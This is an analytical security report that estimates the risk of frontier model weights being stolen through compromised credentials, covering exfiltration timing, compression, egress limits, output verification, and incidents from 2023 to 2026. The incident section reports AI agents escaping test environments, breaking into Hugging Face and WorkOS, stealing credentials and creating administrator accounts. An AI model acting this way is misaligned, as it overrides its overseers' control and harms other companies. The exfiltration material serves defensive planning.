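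The random schedule helps less if the attacker notices each replacement at once. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) points out that an attacker can easily detect when a stolen key has expired, because it stops working. The attacker can then start the next theft immediately, so the main obstacle is how hard that theft is.

Costs therefore matter as much as timing. Bowers and colleagues calculate the score of a defender who moves at exponentially distributed intervals against an attacker who learns the time of the last move. The score rises from about 0.13 when both players' moves cost the same to 0.75 when the attacker's moves cost four times as much, where 1 would mean permanent control at no cost. Microsoft's manual key replacement had a high cost in this sense because it could cause an outage, and Microsoft responded by stopping the replacements.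 Software that issues new keys automatically lowers the cost of each move. Agents that collect thousands of credentials in an afternoon lower the attacker's cost, so the defender has to replace keys more often to achieve the same effect.

By a rough estimate from the dwell-time model, scheduled replacement shortens stays most for the intruders who are least likely to be detected. Suppose the company replaces credentials every 90 days, every replacement removes the intruder, and intruders arrive at random times in that cycle. The average stay then falls from about 20 to 15 days for an intruder with a 5 percent daily chance of detection, and from about 176 to 38 days for the espionage cases. The drop for the espionage cases reduces the example developer's chance of having an intruder on a given day from 18 to 4 percent.

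However, the calculation assumes that the company replaces every credential the intruder has, removes any accounts the intruder created, and leaves no malware that could copy the new credentials. Even a successful reset may interrupt the intruder's access only briefly. When Microsoft cancelled the key that Storm-0558 had been using, the group almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes.

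FlipIt also needs numbers that a developer rarely has. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) objects that the game relies on detailed prior knowledge of the attacker. A developer can estimate what replacing a key costs, but it can hardly know how much a foreign state values another month of access. The more the state values that access, the more often the developer has to replace keys to make the state give up. The game also treats the resource as indivisible, although a stolen login usually opens only part of a company's network. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends FlipIt to insiders, keeps this assumption.

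FlipIt's most serious limitation for model weights is that it scores attackers by their share of time in control. Before points are deducted for moves, an attacker with access on 36 separate days in a year scores the same as one with access for 36 days in a row. If copying the weights takes ten days and has to start again after every reset, only the second attacker can finish.

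## From a compromised account to a copy of the weights

Intruders log in successfully at the example developer 0.40 times a year. To complete a theft, most of them must first reach a system that holds the weights, and all of them must then move 2 terabytes out of the company before somebody cuts off their access. Researchers have modelled the copying in some detail, but they have better data on how fast lateral movement happens than on how often it succeeds.

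### Reaching a system that holds the weights

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that hunts for intruders in its customers' networks, reports that criminals who got beyond the first machine in 2025 had an average breakout time of 29 minutes, measured from initial access to the first move onto another system. That was 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began moving data out within four minutes of getting in.

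These times can help a security team decide how fast it has to respond, but they are much less useful for estimating an intruder's chance of reaching the weights. The average leaves out intruders who never got past the first machine, and a first move may lead only to a neighbouring laptop. A weight thief also needs to reach one of a few systems, whereas a ransomware group can make money from almost any part of a network.

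*FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives the success rate of each attack technique across 145 assessments the agency carried out. These rates are for single steps, so a developer has to combine them to estimate an intruder's chance of reaching the weights. If the path has three steps and each works half the time, an intruder with one attempt at each step reaches the weights 12.5 percent of the time. With three independent attempts at each step, the chance rises to 67 percent. A long stay therefore helps an intruder even before any copying starts, because it allows more attempts.

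A developer can also estimate the chance of an attacker completing the whole path by asking testers to start from ordinary staff accounts and try to reach the weights. It would need many such exercises, because even if ten testers all fail, the true chance could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

If *m* is the chance that an intruder gets from one of the other 2,850 accounts to the weights, the example developer should expect 0.02 + 0.38 × *m* intruders to reach the weights each year. The expected number is 0.024 if *m* is 1 percent, 0.058 if it is 10 percent and 0.21 if it is 50 percent. Once *m* exceeds about 5 percent, most intruders who reach the weights start from accounts without permission to read them. The calculations below use an invented value of 10 percent for *m*, which is the chance of reaching the weights before anyone detects the intruder.

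### Copying time and the chance of finishing

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* models the rest of the theft as a race between copying and detection. In simplified form, the copying time in days is

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / *r*

where *M* is the size of the file, *c* is the effect of compression and *r* is the amount of data that can leave each day without anyone noticing. The paper calls *c* the compression ratio and also writes of 16-fold compression. But a reader who put 16 into the formula would conclude that compression makes copying 16 times slower. The paper's own table of assumptions sets *c* to 1/32, so *c* must mean the fraction of the file that is left.

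As in the simple dwell-time model, the daily chance of detection *p* is constant. The theft fails if defenders detect it before the copy is complete, so the chance of success is (1 − *p*)^*T*.

If a thief can take 100 gigabytes a day from the example developer unnoticed, copying its 2-terabyte file takes 20 days. With a 5 percent daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Compressing the file 16-fold cuts the time to 1.25 days and raises that chance to about 94 percent. The table adds slower rates and a 0.5 percent daily chance of detection, which is close to what Mandiant's espionage cases imply.

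| Data leaving per day | File | Copying time | Success at *p* = 5% | Success at *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | Full | 20 days | 36% | 90% |
| 100 GB | Compressed 16-fold | 1.25 days | 94% | 99% |
| 10 GB | Full | 200 days | Below 0.01% | 37% |
| 10 GB | Compressed 16-fold | 12.5 days | 53% | 94% |
| 1 GB | Full | 2,000 days | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 1 GB | Compressed 16-fold | 125 days | 0.2% | 53% |

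Compressing the file 16-fold helps the thief exactly as much as a 16-fold increase in the rate, so the defender can cancel the advantage by cutting the rate to a sixteenth. Better detection is less effective against a quick copy. At 100 gigabytes a day, a tenfold increase in *p* lowers the chance of stealing the compressed file only from 99 to 94 percent.

With 0.058 intruders a year reaching the weights and *p* at 5 percent, the example developer would expect about 0.021 thefts a year, or one every 48 years, if thieves copy the full file. If they compress the file first, the developer would expect one about every 18 years.

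The paper applies its formula to a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters and a file of 3.6 terabytes. It assumes that the attacker has already compromised a server that answers customers and has a 0.1 percent chance of being detected each day. With the paper's upper estimates of how much traffic the attacker could misuse, stealing the full file through a text-only service would take about 16 years, and stealing a copy compressed to 1/32 of its size would take six months. If each user also received one image a day, the full file would take about four months and the compressed copy about four days. With half an hour of video per user, even the full file could be stolen in under four hours, so compression would hardly matter.

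### How far weights compress

The 16-fold result comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. A company that compresses a model to run it more cheaply needs it to work immediately, but a thief has time to repair it afterwards. The researchers therefore compressed the weights much more heavily than usual. They then decompressed them and trained the damaged model on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of its original training data.

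On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the repaired model answered 54.9 percent of the questions correctly, and the original answered 56.5 percent. A model with random weights scored 25.6 percent after the same repair training, about as well as guessing among four options, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

The actual reduction was 14-fold, slightly less than the factor of 16, because the compressed file used 1.15 bits per weight and the original used 16. The compression also did some damage that the exam score doesn't show. The model's average error in predicting web text (its log loss) rose from 3.28 to 3.69.

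The larger Qwen2-7B lost more, with its exam score dropping from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, or 11-fold compression. But it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

The claims of 100-fold compression and more are extrapolations. The paper suggests that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, because its restored weights stayed numerically close to the originals. The researchers did not run full evaluations of that model, so the result doesn't show that it would still work. Even the 32-fold compression in their timing estimates is slightly more than the heaviest compression in their main tests, which was about 28-fold and lowered Qwen2-1.5B's score to 48.4 percent.

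A frontier developer should also check how precisely it stores its weights. If the example developer already uses 8 bits per weight, going down to 1.15 bits shrinks the file only sevenfold. Copying would then take 2.9 days, and the thief would succeed 86 percent of the time at *p* = 5 percent. It is uncertain whether a frontier model would still work after this much compression, since the file for Qwen2-1.5B is more than 600 times smaller than 2 terabytes.

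The researchers tried to make weights harder to compress by training them differently, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 percent. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. It survived a short period of further training, but they did not test whether it would survive a thief's attempts to remove it. A watermark can help the developer identify a stolen model and find out which system it came from, but it doesn't stop the copying.

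### When the assumptions do not hold

With a constant *p*, a thief should always copy as fast as possible. In practice a sudden jump in traffic attracts attention, and the paper acknowledges that its model ignores this. Suppose instead that the daily chance of detection is proportional to the rate, so that *p* = *k* × *r*. For small *p*, the chance of success is approximately

e^(−*p* × *T*) = e^(−*k* × *M* × *c*)

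If the daily chance of detection is small and proportional to the copying rate, copying faster or slower barely changes the thief's overall chance of success. For example, if copying 100 gigabytes a day carries a 5 percent daily chance of detection, a thief gets the full 2 terabytes about 37 percent of the time. Compression improves the thief's odds because there is less to copy. If the chance of detection rises more steeply than the rate, the thief does better by copying more slowly.

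Caulfield (2025), in *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game*, models such a thief against a defender who sets alarm thresholds. Normal traffic on each network connection varies from one period to the next. An alarm goes off when total traffic exceeds the threshold, and in the model every alarm ends the theft. Low thresholds stop nearly all theft but produce so many false alarms that investigating them can cost more than it saves.

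When Caulfield increased the amount of data, the thief copied at about the same speed for longer, up to 280 to 350 periods instead of 40 to 50. The amount the thief could expect to steal hardly changed, so it became a smaller share of the total. This supports the idea that a large file is easier to protect. More variable traffic helped the thief, who could then copy faster without standing out. The servers that run a model do one predictable job, which should help the defender, but customer demand can vary a lot.

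Caulfield's result may be too favourable to the defender because he assumes that even a false alarm catches the thief. He notes that staff in a real company may dismiss an alarm as false, which would give the thief more time.

The chance of detection also differs between intruders. Suppose half of them face a 5 percent chance of detection each day and the other half face 0.5 percent. If copying the weights takes 200 days, the average chance of finishing undetected is about 18 percent, nearly all of it from the stealthier half. A developer that put the average daily chance of 2.75 percent into the formula would get 0.4 percent. The longer the copy takes, the more the estimate depends on the intruders who are hardest to detect.

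The formula also treats an incomplete copy as worthless, whereas in Caulfield's model the thief gains from every piece. By that measure, a thief who copies 100 gigabytes a day at *p* = 5 percent gets an average of 1.2 of the 2 terabytes, even though only 36 percent of attempts copy everything. Counting every gigabyte equally makes sense for customer records, which are useful individually, but it probably overstates the value of part of a neural network. However, a thief who loses access after ten days might return for the rest if the weights have not changed.

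To prevent this, a developer could regularly rearrange the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces from different days no longer fit together. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested this and found that an attacker could undo the change for a single layer with little compute, but recovering a whole model appeared much harder.

These calculations don't apply to an insider who carries the file out on a storage device. The paper excludes this case because the insider doesn't need the network. A drive that writes 500 megabytes a second could copy the example developer's full file in a little over an hour. At a 5 percent daily chance of detection, the copying would carry almost no risk of detection, and the defence would depend on who can connect a device to the system or take one out of the building.

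### The reasoning behind egress limits

All the estimates so far depend on *p*, which developers can hardly measure. An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time, works even if nobody notices the thief. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that model weights might be much easier to secure than emails or source code because the weights are so large.

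The limit sets a minimum copying time. If the example developer wants the theft of its full file to take at least a year, it can let out no more than 5.5 gigabytes a day. If the file can be compressed 16-fold, the limit drops to 0.34 gigabytes a day. The right minimum depends on how soon the developer expects to find an intruder and how quickly the model will become outdated.

The limit has to apply to the whole system. Ten thousand servers that may each send 1 gigabyte a day can together send 10 terabytes, enough for five copies of the example developer's file. A cap on the main cluster also doesn't protect a copy on a researcher's laptop.

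An upload limit also has to leave room for the answers sent to customers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a defender of the proposal says its core assumption is that normal outgoing traffic is comparable in size to the weights, and considers this reasonably likely for a company's most capable model. If customers received a hundred times the size of the weights every day, a limit high enough to let their answers through would barely slow a thief.

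A developer can tighten the limit without turning customers away by compressing the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to predict the text of chatbot conversations, so that only the unpredictable part needed much space. With small add-ons trained on particular topics, the model reduced the text to about 10 percent of its original size as tokens, compared with 18 percent without them. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so compression helps the defender more than the thief.

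They also tested a much tighter limit, in which the strongest model sends only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model outside the protected system. The weaker model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem, asked Claude Opus ten questions about its solution and tried again. The ten answers total 10 bits, less than a hundredth of a typical full response. Depending on the test, Haiku then solved 7 to 72 percent of the problems that it had failed and Opus had solved.

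Haiku did nearly as well on most tests when it answered its own questions, so most of that improvement did not come from Opus. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 19 percent alone and 23 percent with Opus, and on AIME competition problems it did slightly better alone. The experiments covered only mathematics, science and programming. They do not show that a company could sell access to its best model this way, but ordinary text compression could already support a considerably tighter limit.

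### Checking a model's answers

A thief who has taken over an inference server could also try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a way to check for this, assuming the attacker fully controls the server and works with an outsider who sends the queries.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The company logs every question and answer together with the seed. A separate verification server reruns a random sample of these questions on a trusted copy of the model, using the same seeds. If the inference server logged the model's unaltered output, the new answers should be almost identical to the logged ones.

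They do not match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group calculations. In the experiments, this left the next token uncertain at only about 2 percent of positions. The verification server estimates how likely an honest run would have been to produce each token and flags the unlikely ones. An attacker who wants to avoid detection must choose among the few tokens that would pass, which limits how much information an answer can carry.

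The researchers tested the method on four open models with 500 prompts from real conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, hidden data could make up less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, which would slow a thief at least 200-fold. By their estimate, leaking a 1-terabyte file would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The limit does not depend on how the attacker hides the data, but it was measured on ordinary prompts, and the researchers leave open whether an attacker could find prompts that allow more hidden data.

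The paper gives a false alarm rate of below 1 percent in its abstract and 0.01 percent in its list of contributions. For every million honest tokens, investigators would have up to 10,000 false alarms to check at the first rate and 100 at the second.

If all of the example developer's 100 gigabytes a day were answers to customers, a 0.5 percent limit would let the thief take 0.5 gigabytes a day. Copying the full file would take 4,000 days, and the compressed one 250. Even with a 0.5 percent chance of detection each day, the thief would have only about a 29 percent chance of finishing the compressed copy.

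The company can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. Checking an answer also takes less compute than writing one, because the server can process the whole text in one pass. But checking answers after they are sent only detects the leak. To prevent it, the company would have to hold answers until they pass.

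The method works only if the logs are complete and protected against changes, the attacker cannot control the seeds or predict which answers the company will check, and the verification server is secure. An administrator's stolen login could break more than one of these conditions at once, since it might open the logs and the verification server as well as the inference server. The researchers suggest running the verification server on separate, isolated systems, possibly under a different team. The method also assumes that the weights can leave only through the model's answers, so it does not protect against a thief who uses a researcher's account to copy a checkpoint from the training cluster.

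## What incidents at AI developers and their suppliers show

The example developer's figures are invented, so this section compares them with real break-ins. By mid-November 2026, no frontier developer had disclosed that an outsider used a stolen login to copy the weights of one of its leading models. In the publicly known cases, intruders completed some of the steps needed for such a theft, and many got in through a supplier.

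### Break-ins at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The incident is known only from New York Times reporting published in July 2024. The newspaper reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. It did not report which credential or weakness let the hacker in, or how long the access lasted.

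OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

This incident gives the estimate one case, in which an intruder reached a staff system but not the weights. One failure is almost no evidence about *m*, the chance of getting from an ordinary account to the weights, because an intruder with a 95 percent chance would still fail one time in 20. The hacker may also never have tried to reach the weights. But the employees' forum posts were valuable in themselves, as the kind of research insight that RAND's 2026 study was meant to help protect.

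In 2026, malware that spread through shared software packages stole credentials from OpenAI. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the first wave, in May, compromised more than 170 packages. OpenAI confirmed that this wave affected two employee devices and that the attackers stole a limited amount of credential material, and it replaced certificates as a result. The article doesn't mention any access to weights. The incident is unusually direct evidence of credential theft at a frontier developer. It also fits the earlier point about bunching, since a single campaign hit two machines.

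### Exposed tokens and stored secrets at Hugging Face

Many companies keep private models on Hugging Face, so a token for the right account can be enough to download weights. In late 2023, the security company Lasso searched public code on Hugging Face and GitHub for such tokens. It found 1,681 working tokens for accounts at 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these, 655 also allowed changes, in some cases to widely used models.

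Lasso's own researchers found the tokens. They did not show that criminals had used any of them, or how long the tokens had been exposed, so the total is a count of opportunities for theft. The share of exposed tokens that work can't be calculated from it, because Lasso counted only the valid ones.

Gülen (2024), in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, reports that in 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to Spaces, where users share AI applications. The company suspected that the intruder had reached secrets that customers had deliberately stored there for their applications. It informed law enforcement and data protection agencies. Hugging Face did not explain in its notice how the intruder got in or how long the access lasted, and it reported no theft of weights. One break-in at a store of this kind can expose the credentials of many unrelated organisations on the same day.

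### Using a model without having its weights

Some of the best-known incidents let outsiders use a private model but not copy it. In 2025, an xAI employee left an API key in public code on GitHub. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private models, some of which xAI appeared to have trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian told xAI's security team. Anyone who found the key could have queried those models until xAI revoked it. Nothing in the article suggests that the key also allowed downloading the weights.

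In the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos in April 2026, a small group relied on the access of someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Bloomberg reported that the group had been using the model for about two weeks, although Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations. Information from an earlier breach at Mercor, which supplies AI companies with people to help train their models, helped the group work out where to find it. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's environment. Again, the group could use the model but did not have its weights. MFA does little against this kind of misuse, because the person with the genuine login can pass the second check and then let others in.

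Criminals now do the same thing on a commercial scale, which security companies call LLMjacking. They steal a customer's API key or cloud login, run AI models with it and leave the customer to pay. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a resale service called Jet Night that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls with stolen keys in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed and cancelled their keys, a risk that someone running a stolen copy of the weights would not face.

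Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz traced two stolen company keys and found that thieves tested each within 30 minutes. Heavy use of one key began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The other key turned up after seven days with an apparent resale group, which made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours.

A 12-hour session token would have expired long before the heavy use began. However, it would probably still have worked at the first test, and a thief who wanted weights could have set up another way in then.

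None of these thieves needed the weights to make money, so a developer should not count LLMjacking cases as attempted weight theft. But selling stolen access can also help someone copy a model. Railway, a hosting company whose customers had AI keys stolen in October 2026, suspects that buyers used the keys for distillation, which means querying a model on a large scale to train an imitation. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, Railway had not established whether the attacker ran the resale services involved.

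### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems by combining exposed credentials with software flaws. They had got out of their test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. Both companies have published accounts of the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 10 July one agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face and shared them with the other agents.

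Once inside, the agents collected more credentials, including some for Hugging Face's VPN, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They ran their own code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from control of one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. That is a better guide to how long a capable attacker might take to complete lateral movement than CrowdStrike's 29-minute average, which covers only an intruder's first move to another system. However, this is a single case, and the agents were not looking for weights.

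Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which used AI to separate real signals from routine ones, detected the intrusion. The company found no tampering with public models. Neither company has reported that the agents took any weights.

Published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion give different durations because they measure different periods. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's figure of roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, which is the right figure for estimating dwell time. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's statement that the actions it recovered ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, or four and a half days. This longer period covers the whole campaign, including preparations on a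 server outside Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the first leak from a Hugging Face production machine to 04:38 on 11 July, about 2.4 days before the last recovered action. Hugging Face later corrected its wording to separate the two periods, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

It is harder to say when OpenAI noticed. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity. The technical report, published five weeks later, gives this sequence:

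- In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a software store on OpenAI's network and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the agents' test but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of the software store. They took it offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
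- On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.
- On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. OpenAI had discovered the activity on its own network, but it learned of its part in the Hugging Face intrusion only a week after the intrusion ended. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes the earlier alerts as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

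The events of 19 July also show why an intruder can keep access after being detected. The alert came at 12:03. By 14:43, agents had begun reading 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems, and responders did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37. In a separate test that day, a different model found a signing key that agents had stolen earlier and left in readable storage, and used it to create a new administrator credential. Responders then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had made.

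The agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. According to OpenAI, they used one account to relay traffic and stage files, used another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI has seen no evidence of wider effects on the four services. At least one of the credentials came from a public archive of leaked text, where any attacker could have found it. OpenAI doesn't report how many other logins the agents tried, so the share of exposed credentials that work can't be estimated from these cases.

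The incident provides little evidence about copying weights, because the agents sought small files. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, about 0.04 percent of the example developer's 2 terabytes. To copy all 2 terabytes in 2.4 days, an intruder would have to move about 830 gigabytes a day. At the limit of 5.5 gigabytes a day calculated earlier, an intruder could copy about 13 gigabytes in that time.

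### Suppliers that hold other companies' keys

Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and running AI applications that reported security incidents in October and early November 2026. Several of the attackers tried to get environment variables, the settings where these platforms store customers' passwords and API keys. Wiz found no flaw common to all the incidents and too little evidence to attribute them to one group.

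Infobae reports that Wiz alerted Northflank, one of these platforms, to its breach on 30 October, and that Northflank then told its customers to assume that all their environment variables were compromised. Menow's *Des clés API d’IA utilisées sans autorisation* reports that some customers found unauthorized use of their AI keys. Trigger.dev's chief technology officer wrote in the company's notice, *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026), that an attacker had read the environment variables of some customer organisations and that the company had blocked the method used. He did not say who found the breach or how long it had lasted. Neither company has reported a loss of weights.

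*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026), an article on stolen AI access tokens and AI-assisted hacking, covers these two companies and WorkOS, which sells login systems to other software companies. WorkOS did not yet know who was responsible when it published its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). Its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explains that a security researcher's AI agent had escaped from its test environment and logged in to an internal sales tool without using a stolen token.

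The WorkOS tool was mistakenly exposed to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant only for programmers' local tests. The agent first got in on 25 October. Nobody noticed until 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. By then the agent had finished copying records in bulk, though it reached only sales and support data. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a safer platform but not this one, so the case resembles Midnight Blizzard's entry through a forgotten test account at Microsoft.

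An attack on Railway shows how access through a supplier can spread. On 20 October, an attacker used a software flaw to take a credential meant for routine build tasks. An internal system authenticated the credential as designed, but the authorization check failed, so the system accepted it for much more than those tasks. The attacker eventually reached a machine that could decrypt customers' stored keys. Railway removed the intruder the next day, but according to iTnews the stolen keys led to an estimated $740,000 of unauthorized AI use.

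The other case involved LiteLLM, open-source software that passes requests to many AI models. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, which summarises the project's own analysis, reports that a programmer published a master key by mistake on 27 May 2026. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later, and then released a malicious version of the software that was downloaded about 49,000 times.

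The release process had required approval from an account tied to a particular device. Earlier that week, the project had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could approve a release started by another. The attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers in the same break-in, and used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. RAND's 24-hour delay at SL4 is meant to counter this kind of attack.

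The example developer's 3,000 accounts do not include accounts on its suppliers' own systems. Suppose it has 40 suppliers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is then 87 percent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If only three suppliers hold access that could lead to the weights, the chance of a breach at one or more of those three is 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). These numbers are also invented, but they show why a developer gains more from knowing which suppliers hold such access than from counting all of them.

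### Weights among the compromised data at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, is the only supplier in this group whose compromised data reportedly included weights. It had two breaches in October 2026. In the first, detected on 6 October, someone used internal credentials to read environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. Infobae reports that Fireworks initially found no evidence that models had been accessed. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a later investigation found the attackers had in some cases reached datasets and partly built models.

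The second breach began on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Inc. Russia reports that attackers used this breach to enter Fireworks' development systems on 24 October and that Fireworks detected them the same day. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the company's statement of 9 November lists model weights and datasets among the compromised data. The summary does not specify how many models were involved, who owned them or whether the attackers copied complete files.

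These are probably customers' versions of open models, not the weights of a leading frontier model. The case still matters for the last part of the estimate, because a thief with a dwell time of a day or less is unlikely to copy 2 terabytes through a tight limit but may have enough time to copy a much smaller model. According to iTnews, Fireworks linked a breach to a criminal group engaged in LLMjacking. If so, the attackers may have reached the weights while looking for keys to resell.

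Access also continued at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, after Fireworks had detected the intruders. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key. Inc. Russia reports that an attacker obtained this key, then used credentials found in the exposed data to publish a malicious extension. Cursor blocked the last of this activity on 1 November, eight days after Fireworks noticed the second breach. Measuring dwell time only at the supplier would miss those eight days.

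### The quantity each incident informs

The table shows how long access lasted, where a company or the press has reported it. For exposed keys, it shows how long the key is known to have worked.

| Incident | Access lasted | Found by | Weights taken | What it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Not reported | Not reported | No, according to the press | Chance of reaching the weights |
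| Tokens found by Lasso, 2023 | Unknown | Outside researchers | None reported | Exposure of credentials |
| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Not disclosed | Hugging Face | None reported | Rate and bunching of thefts |
| xAI key, 2025 | At least 59 days | Outside company | None reported | Credential lifetime |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | About two weeks, according to the press | Made public by the press | None reported | Chance that a login works for someone else |
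| OpenAI staff devices, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | None reported | Rate of credential theft |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About two and a half days | Hugging Face | None reported | Lateral movement and dwell time |
| Railway, October 2026 | About one day | Not reported | None reported | Reach of a stolen credential |
| Fireworks AI, 24 October 2026 | Detected the same day | Fireworks AI | Compromised, according to the press | Chance of reaching and copying weights |
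| WorkOS, October 2026 | Five days | An employee | None reported | Weak credentials and dwell time |
| Northflank, October 2026 | Not disclosed | Wiz | None reported | Rate and bunching of thefts |
| Trigger.dev, November 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None reported | Rate and bunching of thefts |

Most of the incidents help with the first half of the estimate, from the theft of a credential to a successful login. Only the Fireworks case is directly relevant to copying weights, and too few details are public to estimate the copying speed or the chance of detection.

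### Why these cases cannot give a yearly rate

Estimating how often such incidents happen requires a count of them, the number of companies that could have had one, and the length of time over which one would have been reported. Only the count is available here, and it is incomplete. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI stayed out of the press for more than a year. The public learned of the agents' behaviour in May and June 2026 only after the agents had broken into another company.

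The reporting gap is probably widest for theft of model weights, which is the theft that matters most. Companies have strong reasons to disclose a breach when it affects customers. Uber, for example, is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers whose personal data the Fireworks breach exposed. Theft of a developer's own weights would expose no customer accounts and, unlike misuse of an API key, would run up no bill. OpenAI said it did not announce the 2023 intrusion partly because no customer data was involved, and the same reasoning could apply to a theft of weights.

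Outside reviews only partly fill the gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alerts in June and on 5 July, and the response on 19 and 20 July. Early statements can also be wrong. Fireworks first reported no sign of access to models, so a record made at that point would have misclassified the case.

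The estimated rate also depends heavily on the period chosen. Wiz's 14 platforms reported their incidents over the 31 days from 6 October to 5 November 2026. At that pace there would be about 165 a year, but nobody knows how many platforms were at risk or whether the next month will be similar. The incidents at Notion and Cursor also followed from the one at Fireworks, so the three are weaker evidence of how often break-ins happen than three separate attacks would be.

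Even if the leading developers have disclosed no thefts, their record is consistent with a wide range of theft rates. Suppose five companies went four years, or 20 company-years in total, with no disclosed theft of weights through a stolen login. If every theft became public, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate would be 3/20, or 0.15 thefts per company a year. If only one theft in three became public, the limit would be 0.45. The example developer's estimates of one theft every 48 years for the full file and one every 18 years for a compressed copy are both well below these limits, but the record would also be consistent with rates ten times lower.

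## Which controls the estimates support

The example developer cannot tell from the public record whether to expect a theft every 20 years or every 200, but it can still use its estimate to compare controls. If its estimate of the rate of credential theft is three times too high, its estimate of the risk is three times too high under every option, so the ranking of the options stays the same. Errors about detection or the attacker's skill matter more because they can change the ranking.

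The four quantities combine into an expected number of thefts of the weights per year:

*E* = *r* × *w* × (*A*₁ + *m* × *A*₂) × (1 − *p*)^*T*

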